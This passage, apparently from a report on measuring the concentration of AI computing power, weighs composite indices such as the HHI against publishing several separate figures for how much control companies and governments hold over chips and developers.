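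The choice of scale also affects a country's score. If HHIs from 0 to 10,000 are converted to scores from 0 to 100, an HHI of 2,220 becomes 22. If the least concentrated country in the sample instead scores 0 and the most concentrated scores 100, the same HHI could become 0 or 100, and adding a new country could change the other countries' scores.

An index's publisher can at least report how much the ranking depends on the weights. In this example, Norland ranks higher under about 47% of possible weightings and Ostria under about 53%, so a careful publisher would call them tied. A ranking is much better supported if one country comes out ahead under every reasonable weighting.

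### One number or several

Kim and colleagues argue for a single number on practical grounds. The Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, changed how governments discuss development because people could understand it and use it to compare countries. Merger regulators use the HHI as a common starting point. Separate tables of chips, votes and legal powers would probably get less attention, and a government could cite whichever one made it look best.

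A single number is also useful for tracking one well-defined quantity over time. The rise in the five hyperscalers' share from 63% to 71% is informative because Epoch used the same owners, unit and method for both dates. Only a large error that affected just one of the dates would reverse the trend.

The case against using a single number is stronger when the number is supposed to measure control as a whole. For the United States, the effective number is 4.5 or 1, depending on whether the government can direct the companies, and an average of the two would describe neither situation. Kim and colleagues list using one number among the common mistakes in measuring power, and plan to publish detailed profiles alongside any total. Companies could also manipulate an official score. If regulators counted each subsidiary as a separate holder, a hyperscaler could lower its country's HHI by dividing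 its data centers among ten subsidiaries with the same chief executive.

It is better to publish a few numbers with their units, such as "4.5 effective developers", "71% with five owners" and "one person's consent to reassign Meta's chips". A composite index can still help an analyst choose which countries to examine first, but a law or treaty should not depend on its score. If a rule needs a numerical limit, the number of people who must agree to a specific use is closer to what most people mean by control, and an inspector could check it against a company's actual permissions.
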